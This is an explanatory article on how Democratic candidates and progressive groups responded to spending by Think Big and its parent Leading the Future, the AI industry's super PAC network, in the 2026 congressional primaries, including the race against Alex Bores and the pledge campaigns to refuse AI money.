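# How Democratic politicians and progressive groups responded to Think Big and Leading the Future

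## What Think Big is and what it spent in Democratic primaries

Think Big is an American super PAC that works on races involving Democrats. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Think Big's parent is Leading the Future (LTF), a network that investors and executives in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry launched in August 2025 to help politicians who favour the industry's growth and oppose those who would regulate it more tightly. During the 2026 congressional elections, Think Big spent nearly $19 million campaigning for or against candidates, most of it in primaries, where a party's voters choose their nominee. More than two-fifths of the total went to attacking Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety. The rest supported sixteen other Democrats, and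 the party argued over whether Democrats should accept such help.

### The network and its donors

Two political operatives, one from each party, lead Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

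Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) describes the committees in detail. The nonprofit, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, filed it in May with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces campaign finance law. LTF registered on August 15, 2025, and had bought no ads for or against candidates by the time of the complaint. It collected large donations and passed the money to two other super PACs, one for each party: American Mission, which registered five days after LTF and backs Republicans, and Think Big, which registered on October 15 and backs Democrats. Their websites had almost the same mission statement, with the party's name changed. Think Big's was to back Democrats "who champion a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and to oppose those who do not.

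The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns on AI. It is a "dark money" group, meaning it does not have to disclose its donors. Another super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centres in mid-October 2026, according to *Leading the Future*, Citation Needed's profile of the network in a database of election spending.

Very few people supplied the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million through their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, appears in the filings only on the Republican side, where a company that seems to be his gave American Mission $250,000. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that Greg Brockman described the gift as personal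 and that OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

LTF announced much larger sums than it reported to the FEC. It claimed $100 million at launch. By February 2026 it had announced more than $125 million, though the lead committee had reported raising $50.1 million in 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). In April the announced figure passed $140 million. The lead committee's reported total for the whole cycle is $75.1 million, according to Citation Needed's tally.

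Part of the gap exists because the Brockmans gave only half of the $50 million that LTF had said they would give. Another part may be money that went to Build American AI, since the announced totals covered "affiliated groups" and that group's receipts are not public. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and then, on separate lines, attributes half of the same money to each founder. Adding all three lines counts the money twice, which Campaign Legal Center's list of donors, totaling about $125 million, appears to do.

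### A national framework in place of a "patchwork"

Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the launch announcement, in which the founders said they intended LTF to be the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". They promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. In a statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, Vlasto and Moffatt accused their opponents of trying to "erect a patchwork of regulation".

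Congress has passed no general statute on AI, so the patchwork consists of state laws, including New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote. LTF wants a single federal framework to preempt, or override, these laws. That would clearly appeal to a company that sells the same model in all fifty states. The effect on the public would depend on what the federal law contains. A demanding law could protect people in states that have done nothing, while a weak one would remove protections that some states already have and put little in their place.

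Critics could point to a budget bill the House of Representatives passed in 2025, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The Senate dropped it after objections from both parties.

LTF's leaders later described their aim in gentler terms. In April 2026, they said they would judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI that creates American jobs" and keeps users and families safe (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*). The network did not require Democrats to oppose all regulation. In May, it endorsed Ritchie Torres, Rob Menendez and Val Hoyle, all of whom had said that AI needs rules, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted.

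### The method: Fairshake

LTF took its method and some of its people from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Vlasto is also a Fairshake spokesman, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as amassing a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who oppose the rules the industry prefers, and spending freely on allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a crypto sceptic.

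The attacks are aimed as much at other legislators as at the candidate. A legislator who watches a colleague lose after a $10 million attack can see what might happen to anyone who crosses the industry, and the money left in the fund maintains that threat without being spent. This is one reason the fund's size matters before anyone spends it, and perhaps a reason to announce the largest figure available. In Bores's case, Campaign Legal Center quoted a *New York Times* report that the super PAC was "trying to make an example of him".

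Because of the two-party design, the same fund that helps Democrats also helps their opponents. According to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), Ron Conway, a technology investor and major Democratic donor, was furious with Fairshake in the summer of 2024 over a $12 million purchase. A year later Conway was among LTF's backers and gave $500,000 directly to Think Big. By Citation Needed's count, half of the network's $37.6 million in election spending supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and the remaining 22 percent opposed a Democrat, Bores.

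An outside group with a few million dollars can be one of the biggest spenders in a primary, because the parties' own big super PACs mostly save their money for close general elections. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* ranked the outside spenders in House primaries shortly before New York voted. Think Big came fourth with $8.2 million. Fairshake's Democratic arm came first with $15.8 million, followed by United Democracy Project, an affiliate of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, and an organisation aligned with it.

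### What a candidate can refuse

Think Big is a super PAC that makes independent expenditures. Federal law defines these as payments for messages that expressly call for the election or defeat of an identified candidate and that the spender has not coordinated with any campaign or party committee. The money never reaches the candidate, so the candidate cannot return it. Nor does the candidate approve the scripts or have the power to order the ads off the air, whether they are supportive or critical. Democrats are commonly said to "take" or "refuse" AI money, but for nearly all of the money in question, this is not literally true.

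A candidate can publicly reject the endorsement, ask the group to stay out of the race, and tell voters that the help is unwelcome, but the group is free to ignore all of this. Discussing the ads privately with their sponsor would be worse, since the campaign would risk the coordination that the law forbids. However, if one of LTF's donors gives directly to the campaign, within the legal limits, the campaign can decline or return the money.

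"Accepting" the network's support usually means welcoming an endorsement or saying nothing while the ads run, and "refusing" it means disavowing them. A candidate who does so may lose very little, because the ads can keep helping, or a great deal, if the group responds by spending elsewhere. Campaign Legal Center doubts that the separation between candidates and outside groups is very strict in practice. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it called for stronger and better-enforced rules to make outside spending truly independent.

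### The races

Think Big had raised $25.0 million by October 14, 2026, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page in a tracker that draws on FEC filings. All of it came from LTF except half a million dollars from Conway. By December 1, Think Big had spent $18.79 million on independent expenditures. The table lists the six races where it had spent the most by that date. The sums cover the whole election cycle, so they include anything Think Big spent on a candidate after the primary.

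| Candidate | House seat | Think Big's side | Sum | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | New York 12th | Against | $8.16 million | Lost |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | Illinois 2nd | For | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Melissa Bean | Illinois 8th | For | $1.14 million | Won |
| Ben McAdams | Utah 1st | For | $1.13 million | Won nomination |
| Ritchie Torres | New York 15th | For | $1.12 million | Not confirmed |
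| Joe Morelle | New York 25th | For | $0.99 million | Not confirmed |

Eleven more Democrats, most of them sitting members of the House, had between about $288,000 and $705,000 each in support.

The results are not a reliable measure of the spending's effect. Jackson received more support from Think Big than any other candidate but still lost, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Bean won, but she also had backers with more money than Think Big, including the AIPAC-aligned group Elect Chicago Women, which spent $9.8 million on Bean and one other Illinois candidate. The progressive news site Common Dreams credited money from crypto, pro-Israel groups and LTF for Bean's victory over Junaid Ahmed, whom the left-wing group Justice Democrats supported.

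The result of the Bores race is even harder to interpret. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, so the network got the result it wanted. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and the rival network Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what Think Big spent against him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge puts the two sides' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. By either count, the race accounted for a large share of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on both parties' primaries.

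Public First began some months after LTF as a counterweight to it, and favours stronger AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of its leaders. Like LTF, it combines a nonprofit with super PACs. The nonprofit, Public First Action, need not name its donors, and one of the three super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC, handles Democratic races. By the end of June 2026 the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

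The AI company Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has given Public First Action $40 million in two gifts. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction on the first gift became public only when reporters asked about it. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out that the general belief that Anthropic was backing Public First had made it look like a stronger opponent than it was. The restriction does not cover the nonprofit's other money, of which $15.4 million had reached Jobs and Democracy PAC by early November. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to another of the super PACs. The two networks are closer on policy than their feud suggests. An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's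 office noted that both accept some guardrails and agree on the need to protect children online.

A Campaign Legal Center complaint alleges that Think Big paid for its advertising through a shell company, Lantern Production Consultants, that conceals the firms that did the work. The center found that 96.8 percent of Think Big's early spending, about $6.5 million, went to Lantern. The company was formed two weeks after Think Big registered, uses a rented mailbox in Nevada as its address and has no other known client. Campaign Legal Center acknowledged that three FEC commissioners had taken a narrower view of the reporting rule in an earlier case.

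The ads often did not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the Leading the Future and Public First networks. In Utah, Think Big told voters that they could trust McAdams, who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission, which was also funded by Leading the Future, promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

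## How the candidates it attacked or supported answered

On November 17, 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, who was running for the open House seat in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Bores presented the attack as a reason to support him and was raising money from it before noon that day. The Democrats the network supported were in a more awkward position, because they had to account for help that many of their voters disliked and that they could not return. A few defended the help and two kept some distance from it. Most have left no public statement about it, and none appears to have disavowed it.

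### The case against Bores

Bores, a member of the State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The legislature had passed the bill by November, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, a copy of a CNBC report, quotes Moffatt and Vlasto accusing Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI.

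Bores responded by citing his master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade in the industry. He said the network's donors were "scared of people who understand their business regulating their business". Later that morning he asked for contributions from anyone who did not want "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy". In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he described the $100 million fund as a venture capital investment that made sense if control over AI policy could return trillions.

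Bores and the network were closer on preemption than either side made it sound. He accepted that Congress could override state laws once it had dealt with the problem itself. "The question should be, has Congress solved the problem?" he said in *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, a TechCrunch report. The network also says it wants a federal law. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress acted. Bores thought states should act in the meantime.

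Hochul signed the act in December, after trying to weaken it. The final version allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the bill the legislature passed.

The advertising changed as the primary approached. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). By June the ads were questioning whether voters could trust Bores. *'I got crushed'*, a *Los Angeles Times* report by Wieder, describes one that brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. The ad included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The question was odd coming from a group that had objected to Bores's safety law, but it probably suited Democratic primary voters better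 than a defence of innovation would have.

Bores's message had a weakness. He campaigned against "oligarchs" while other wealthy people in technology paid for ads on his behalf, and his main opponent, Micah Lasher, accused him of relying on a different set of tech oligarchs, according to The Information's *How One Silicon Valley Congressman is Trying Get AI Mega Money Out*.

### Who came to Bores's defence

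The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that wants tighter rules for technology companies, responded the day of the announcement. Its director, Sacha Haworth, called the attacks "a badge of honor" and proof that voters could trust Bores to put the public ahead of the industry. The group overstated LTF's goal when it claimed that the network had launched explicitly to attack Democrats who pursue AI safety laws. LTF had promised from the start to support candidates in both parties.

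Other progressive organisations spent money to make the same argument. Guardrails Alliance PAC, a super PAC that registered in May 2026, got its money from two unions (the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors), the Working Families Party, Movement Voter Project, UltraViolet Action and individual donors, some of them tech workers. It first spent $250,000, during early voting in June, on two videos about who was trying to defeat Bores, Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect*.

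The organisers did not expect a quarter of a million dollars to compete with the $7.6 million Think Big had spent by then. Adam Green, a board member of the PAC's sister nonprofit, said the aim was to "turn their volume from an asset to a liability". If voters knew who had paid for an ad, each further showing might hurt the sponsor. Green's model was the 2025 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, in which he said Elon Musk's spending had driven people to vote against Musk's candidate. Green also thought Anthropic, whatever its resources, lacked the "clean hands" to make this case against another AI company.

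Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and left over its immigration work for the Trump administration. Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder of Guardrails Alliance, said the network had singled him out because the industry was "treating him as a defector", as a warning to other insiders who might go into government and regulate it.

Most of the money for Bores came from Public First, which entered the race in February (Bellan, 2026, *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC*). Brad Carson had pledged to enter any competitive race in which LTF spent money. One of Public First's ads presented the RAISE Act as the main reason to elect Bores, who "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be". The two networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in other races, so this was one of the few in which voters heard an argument about it.

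By mid-February, Think Big (2026) had reported $1.2 million of the $8.16 million it eventually spent against Bores. Published totals for the whole race vary because they count different groups. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two networks. Subtracting Think Big's spending leaves about $13 million for Public First's side, less than Stan's $15 million. Stan's figure may also include Dream NYC, a separate but allied super PAC that spent more than $1.7 million. Its biggest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on AI safety. The highest total is $27 million, from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), which counts $19 million from all the pro-safety groups and $8 million from Think Big. The $19 million probably includes Dream NYC's spending and the $3.5 million that Wimbish attributed to Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor.

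### What each side made of the result

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote. Both leading candidates supported AI regulation, and Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment. This was slightly unfair to both companies, since the money linked to OpenAI was Brockman's own and Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections.

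Bores's allies claimed some success. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which had supported the RAISE Act, argued that Bores had been polling in single digits before LTF got involved and that the backlash had "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios. Months later, Bores said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

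The attack clearly made Bores better known, but how much it raised his vote is much harder to judge, because Public First and others were spending even more to promote him at the same time. Favourable advertising worth $13 million could lift a candidate from single digits without any backlash against the attack.

Asked about the loss, Vlasto did not celebrate, but said the network would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the restraint as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat. Another possible explanation is that gloating would have drawn attention to Lasher's views. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a left-of-centre technology trade group, thought neither network had got what it wanted. LTF had not kept a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Public First had not got its champion elected. Lasher had also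 been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him.

### Jackson and Hoyle defend the support

Jesse Jackson Jr.'s campaign gave the fullest defence of Think Big's help. Jackson was trying to win back his old House seat on the South Side of Chicago and in its suburbs. His spokesman, John Digles, told The American Prospect (2026) that Jackson believed "underserved communities must not miss another economic shift". Digles said some self-described progressives were promoting a "regressive fear" of AI that would leave the district further behind. He also called for regulation, so long as it met those communities' needs.

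Robert Peters, a state senator running against Jackson, focused on money rather than AI. He called the AI, crypto and pro-Israel groups' spending "corrupt politics" that put great economic power in very few hands. In ABC7 Chicago's *3 frontrunners, millions in super PAC spending crowd Dem primary race*, he objected to "billionaire, right-wing donors" trying to buy a seat in a working-class Black district. Peters had a personal stake, since Fairshake was spending against him. Donna Miller, the eventual winner, said that the media and her opponents were raising the subject, not voters. She had a reason to hope that was true, since she was benefiting from AIPAC's ads.

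Val Hoyle, a congresswoman from Oregon, took longer to reach a similar position. After LTF endorsed her in May, she first said that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesman, Edward Walrod, said that she had not sought the endorsement and had learned of it when the PAC announced it. LTF supported a White House attempt to override state AI laws, which Hoyle had earlier denounced as a "Big Tech backroom deal". After Transformer asked the network for comment for its article *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, Hoyle's office began sending new statements. In the last of them, she said LTF had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation", and that Democrats could not ignore the industry.

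The sequence suggests that someone at the network complained, although nothing in the account proves it. Hoyle's stated reason for engaging was that workers need a seat at the table when the rules are written, or they will be "on the menu". This is a common position among politicians close to organised labour, and she could hold it without sharing the network's views.

Walrod said the endorsement followed a questionnaire that Hoyle had filled out for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, so she had taken part in the process that led to LTF's backing even if she did not ask for it. Walrod also said there was no money to reject, although Think Big had already disclosed spending $292,419 to support her. He may not have known that the two groups were connected. Hoyle's primary opponent, Melissa Bird, attacked her for taking corporate PAC money. Hoyle won with 78 percent of the vote.

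### The letter of April 15

On April 15, 2026, fourteen groups wrote to five House Democrats whom LTF had endorsed: Yvette Clarke of New York, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) organised the letter. Common Cause, Friends of the Earth, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and several children's online safety groups also signed.

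The groups asked the members to disavow LTF and reject its endorsement. They argued that preemption would remove state protections for children and consumers and leave Trump with authority over AI. They also argued that the money came from Trump's backers, so a Democrat who kept the endorsement was siding with people who were also funding the other party's leader. The second argument was probably more damaging in a Democratic primary, but the letter exaggerated slightly when it listed Palantir's leadership among the sources of more than $50 million, because Joe Lonsdale's only apparent gift had gone to the Republican arm.

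Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, is the only one of the five with a known response. He did not answer when San José Spotlight asked whether he would reject the endorsement. His office said that it expected no money from the PAC and that he thinks federal law should override state rules only if it first provides for transparency, child safety and the management of risks from AI agents. Ro Khanna, a neighbouring congressman who wants to ban super PACs, defended Liccardo as "principled, independent, thoughtful" and blamed the campaign finance system.

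The Information later reported that in early April, after a reporter's call alerted Liccardo's campaign to the coming endorsement, a staff member privately texted LTF that the endorsement was fine but the campaign did not want its financial support. Liccardo said the network was not spending in his race, so there was "nobody who can say, 'Sam's doing their bidding.'" His objection was largely tactical, as he thought millions of dollars in industry ads put voters off and made AI's reputation worse.

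Liccardo does accept technology money through his own small PAC, Innovation for Good, which takes contributions of up to $5,000 from people at companies such as Google and OpenAI. The PAC also brings Democrats from competitive districts to meet donors. He and his staff had raised about $1.1 million for other candidates this way. He could turn down LTF's money because his seat was safe. The endorsement does not seem to have shaped his views on preemption. Axios (2025) reported that he discussed a preemptive federal standard with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in July 2025, a month before the network launched.

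Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez and Subramanyam are not known to have replied to the open letter. This does not show they approved of the endorsement. Any of them may have replied privately, and a member with a safe seat may see little to gain from replying at all.

The support still caused Gomez some trouble. Months before LTF endorsed him, his left-wing challenger, Angela Gonzales-Torres, had already made outside money the theme of her campaign, telling The Intercept (2025) that she had not come to the district to be "a politician funded by corporate super PACs". Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that in October 2026 the group included Gomez and two Republicans in a $1.2 million campaign against candidates the network had backed.

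### Support without a public answer

Ben McAdams, a former congressman running in a four-way primary in Utah's 1st District, received more than $1 million in support from Think Big and seems to have made no public statement about it. Nate Blouin, one of his three progressive opponents, called the race an attempt by billionaires to buy a seat and wanted a moratorium on new AI infrastructure. Deseret News (2026) reported that McAdams had disclosed owning stock in a large AI data centre under construction in the state, though he and Blouin both opposed a larger and more controversial project near the Great Salt Lake.

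The ads for McAdams bothered some voters. Shaun Paddock told Deseret News (2026) that they had filled her mailbox and Instagram feed. "I don't know who's bankrolling him but I'm over it," she said, and voted for another candidate. She was complaining about the volume of ads and did not know which industry was behind them. Another outside group, New Democrat Majority, had spent a similar amount for McAdams, and he had raised three times as much as his nearest rival. He won the nomination despite any resentment the ads caused.

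Melissa Bean of Illinois also has no known statement about Think Big's support. Ritchie Torres's spokesman, Benny Stanislawski, responded to Transformer but did not answer its specific questions about the endorsement. In September the network endorsed four House Democrats for the general election: Emilia Sykes of Ohio, Steven Horsford of Nevada, Joe Morelle of New York and Greg Stanton of Arizona. Their views of the endorsement are not on record either.

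### Menendez runs against data centres

Rob Menendez of New Jersey came closest to campaigning against his own backers. In May, while Think Big was reporting $661,899 in spending for him, an ad paid for by his campaign was telling voters in his district, "High prices are no accident – it's AI data centers" (Fox, 2026, *All of a sudden, the AI industry is spending big*). The ad also blamed chief executives who did not pay their fair share and "Trump's illegal wars".

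Menendez's primary opponent, Mussab Ali, accused him of "inviting MAGA-aligned dark money forces to bail him out". The donors did have ties to Trump, but Think Big discloses its donors, and Ali offered no evidence that Menendez had invited the group's help. Menendez had said in March that he did not need outside groups to win. His campaign manager, Ryan Eustace, answered that Menendez had led legislation to hold AI companies accountable and "has no responsibility for what an independent expenditure does".

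Eustace was right about the law, but Menendez could still have told voters that he did not want the help, and his campaign's answer did not say so. The network kept supporting Menendez even though he blamed its industry for electricity bills. Vlasto said the network endorsed Menendez, Hoyle and Torres because they would put "the politics and extremes aside" and work on a national framework. The network may have decided that having a friendly member on the House committee with a say over AI policy mattered more than an ad criticizing its industry.

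Candidates elsewhere found it easier to refuse PAC support. Paul Kendrick, running for the Illinois State House, told the *Chicago Tribune* that he did not want the support of a separate PAC funded by Meta. In Manhattan, Jack Schlossberg, who finished third behind Lasher and Bores, advertised that he had taken no AI PAC money, but he had accepted a donation from Ron Conway, the only investor who had given directly to Think Big.

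## The campaign to make Democrats refuse AI industry money

From the spring of 2026, progressives asked Democrats to promise to reject the AI industry's support. They built a website to track the spending, wrote a pledge and recruited more than 50 organisations and a few members of Congress. Such a promise would have made it harder for Rob Menendez's campaign to say, as it did, that he had no responsibility for an independent expenditure. The party's national committee condemned "dark money" in general but required nothing of its candidates.

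### How the demand grew

Usamah Andrabi, the communications director of Justice Democrats, wanted the left to campaign against the AI industry as it had against AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. In *AI Is the New AIPAC* (2026), he credited a coalition called Reject AIPAC with making the lobby so unpopular that it had to work through shell PACs.

Two days later, on March 26, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York wrote on X, "Politicians — especially Dems — should pledge not to take AI money" (Fox News, 2026). She argued that Democrats who took it would lose voters' trust, and that the money would "end up being toxic anyway". Justin Pearson, a Tennessee legislator running for Congress, replied "Yes!!!!!!!!" Ocasio-Cortez did not specify whose money counted as AI money, or what candidates should do about ads they had not requested.

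The April 15 letter was narrower, asking five members to disavow one network. On June 10, the advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch, a website that tracks LTF's spending through FEC filings, which gave campaigners a way to find other politicians LTF backed. Common Dreams reported that the site covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates from both parties at launch. Demand Progress' announcement, *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), used "dark money" loosely, since LTF's super PACs disclose their spending and donors.

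In August, Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, urged fellow Democrats to reject the industry's support and predicted that LTF and similar donors would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today", Common Dreams reported. More than 170 Democratic organisers and staffers made their own appeal. By October 1, Casar was calling on all Democrats to refuse the money and saying the effort was having an impact, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026).

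The network's spending pattern fits Casar's claim but does not prove it. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and feared for their jobs. That hostility could have made the super PACs cautious even without a pledge.

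On October 7, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter from Guardrails Action that threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation. A candidate could meet this policy demand while Think Big's ads were still running.

### The Bleeding the Future pledge

The most organised version of the demand came from QuitGPT, a group that had run a boycott of ChatGPT. Its campaign site, *Bleeding the Future*, has a pledge to "REJECT Leading the Future". The group also sponsors an Action Network petition, *No AI money in politics*, which calls on politicians to reject all funding from LTF and publicly condemn its attempts to undermine "common-sense laws that protect Americans from AI".

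The first demand is almost impossible to break because a super PAC cannot give a candidate money, but the second requires something a candidate can do. Neither covers personal donations from LTF's backers, which are the only contributions a campaign could return. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts went further than the petition when he signed it, calling on Congress to reject "every penny" from LTF and from the "MAGA tech oligarchs who fund it".

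QuitGPT says its coalition has more than 50 grassroots organisations, including the climate groups Sunrise and Third Act, the progressive network Indivisible, the immigrant rights groups Make the Road and Mijente, and End Citizens United, which campaigns against big money in politics. Casar and Representative Pat Ryan of New York signed the pledge, as did House candidates Tom Perriello of Virginia and Angela Gonzales-Torres of California. Ryan said the network's backers were trying to buy elections "to silence us".

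These five probably gave up little by signing. None is known to have had LTF's endorsement, and Gonzales-Torres was running against Jimmy Gomez, who did have it. Markey had opposed the network's main policy before the pledge existed. In November 2025, he and Warren urged fellow Democrats to block a moratorium on state AI laws, calling it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech". Signing would be harder for Democrats whom LTF had endorsed, and none of them is known to have signed.

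The campaign's description of the super PAC is exaggerated. QuitGPT says "ChatGPT & Palantir" built it, but the large gifts came from the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz. The petition lists the fund at $140 million in one place and $200 million in another, both far more than Leading the Future's lead committee has reported raising.

### Trump's donors, weaker rules and lost trust

Campaigners often ran three arguments together, though each depends on different evidence.

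One argument for refusing the money is that the donors also support Trump and other Republicans. Common Dreams counted Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz among the top donors to Trump's movement, and half of the network's election spending supported Republicans. A Democrat who welcomes the ads also helps the donors present their fund as bipartisan. But refusing the help would not take money away from Republicans. It might even leave more for them, since Leading the Future can move money from Think Big to American Mission, its Republican counterpart. The argument is therefore more about whom a Democrat should be associated with than about what the spending does. It would also be much weaker if the same donors stopped supporting Trump, even if they wanted the same AI laws.

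The claim that the money buys weaker rules is more serious. QuitGPT exaggerates when it says LTF's main goal is to "destroy AI regulation by any means". LTF has said it supports rules to protect children and privacy, but its nonprofit, Build American AI, opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt state laws. Colin McGlynn, an adviser at Demand Progress's sister organisation, said that candidates who claimed to favour regulation while taking money from its opponents had "lost credibility". He was particularly concerned about Ritchie Torres.

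It is hard to tell whether industry support changes politicians' views or goes to those who already agree with the industry. Sam Liccardo, for instance, was discussing a preemptive federal standard before Leading the Future existed. Campaign Legal Center argues that outside spending often shapes what successful candidates do in office, citing the oil, drug and crypto industries as precedents.

Fear of the network's spending may influence legislators more than gratitude for its support. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who had been raising money for Democrats around the country, acknowledged that corporate money had a chilling effect on both parties, according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. A pledge does little about this, because a legislator who refuses the network's help can still worry about becoming its next target.

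Casar relied mainly on the argument about trust. He thought Democrats should win voters over by standing with the large majority who want AI regulation, "even if it means we don't win over all the money". A Gallup poll from September 2025 found such a majority, with 80 percent of American adults wanting the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But voters can support regulation without caring who paid for a candidate's ads.

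Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI money fared worse with voters than AIPAC money. NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026) cited an analysis by the progressive think tank Data for Progress, which found that Democrats who took corporate PAC money performed "significantly worse" against a Republican than those who refused it. This finding may not apply to a super PAC's ads, because corporate PACs give directly to campaigns.

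A pollster can also tell people where the money came from, but an ad praising Ben McAdams for fighting MAGA gives viewers little reason to think about AI. McAdams, Hoyle and Bean all won their primaries with Think Big's help. Stan reported that most Republicans with AI super PAC backing lost in November, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the president's party usually does badly in midterm elections, so those defeats are weak evidence about whether AI money hurts a Democrat.

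### Objections to a pledge

LTF is not known to have replied to the pledge. It generally defends itself by saying that it wants a national framework, and it can point to its endorsements of Democrats who call for AI regulation. Hoyle's argument about a seat at the table is also a reason not to refuse the money in advance.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to giving up outside money altogether. He could accept limits in primaries if they applied evenly, but said Democrats "can't be handcuffing ourselves" in general elections while Republicans use dark money, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. His worry is reasonable in a close race against a Republican. It applies less to safe Democratic seats, where the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress and where outside groups had concentrated their early House spending.

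Some Democrats who had already sworn off corporate PAC money complained about how long it took to replace. One House member told NOTUS that meetings with individual donors now determined whether the member attended committee. NOTUS (2026) also reported that a Democratic operative thought challengers had it easier because few corporate PACs want to give to them. Candidates whom the network would never support can likewise sign the AI pledge most easily.

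### What the unions did

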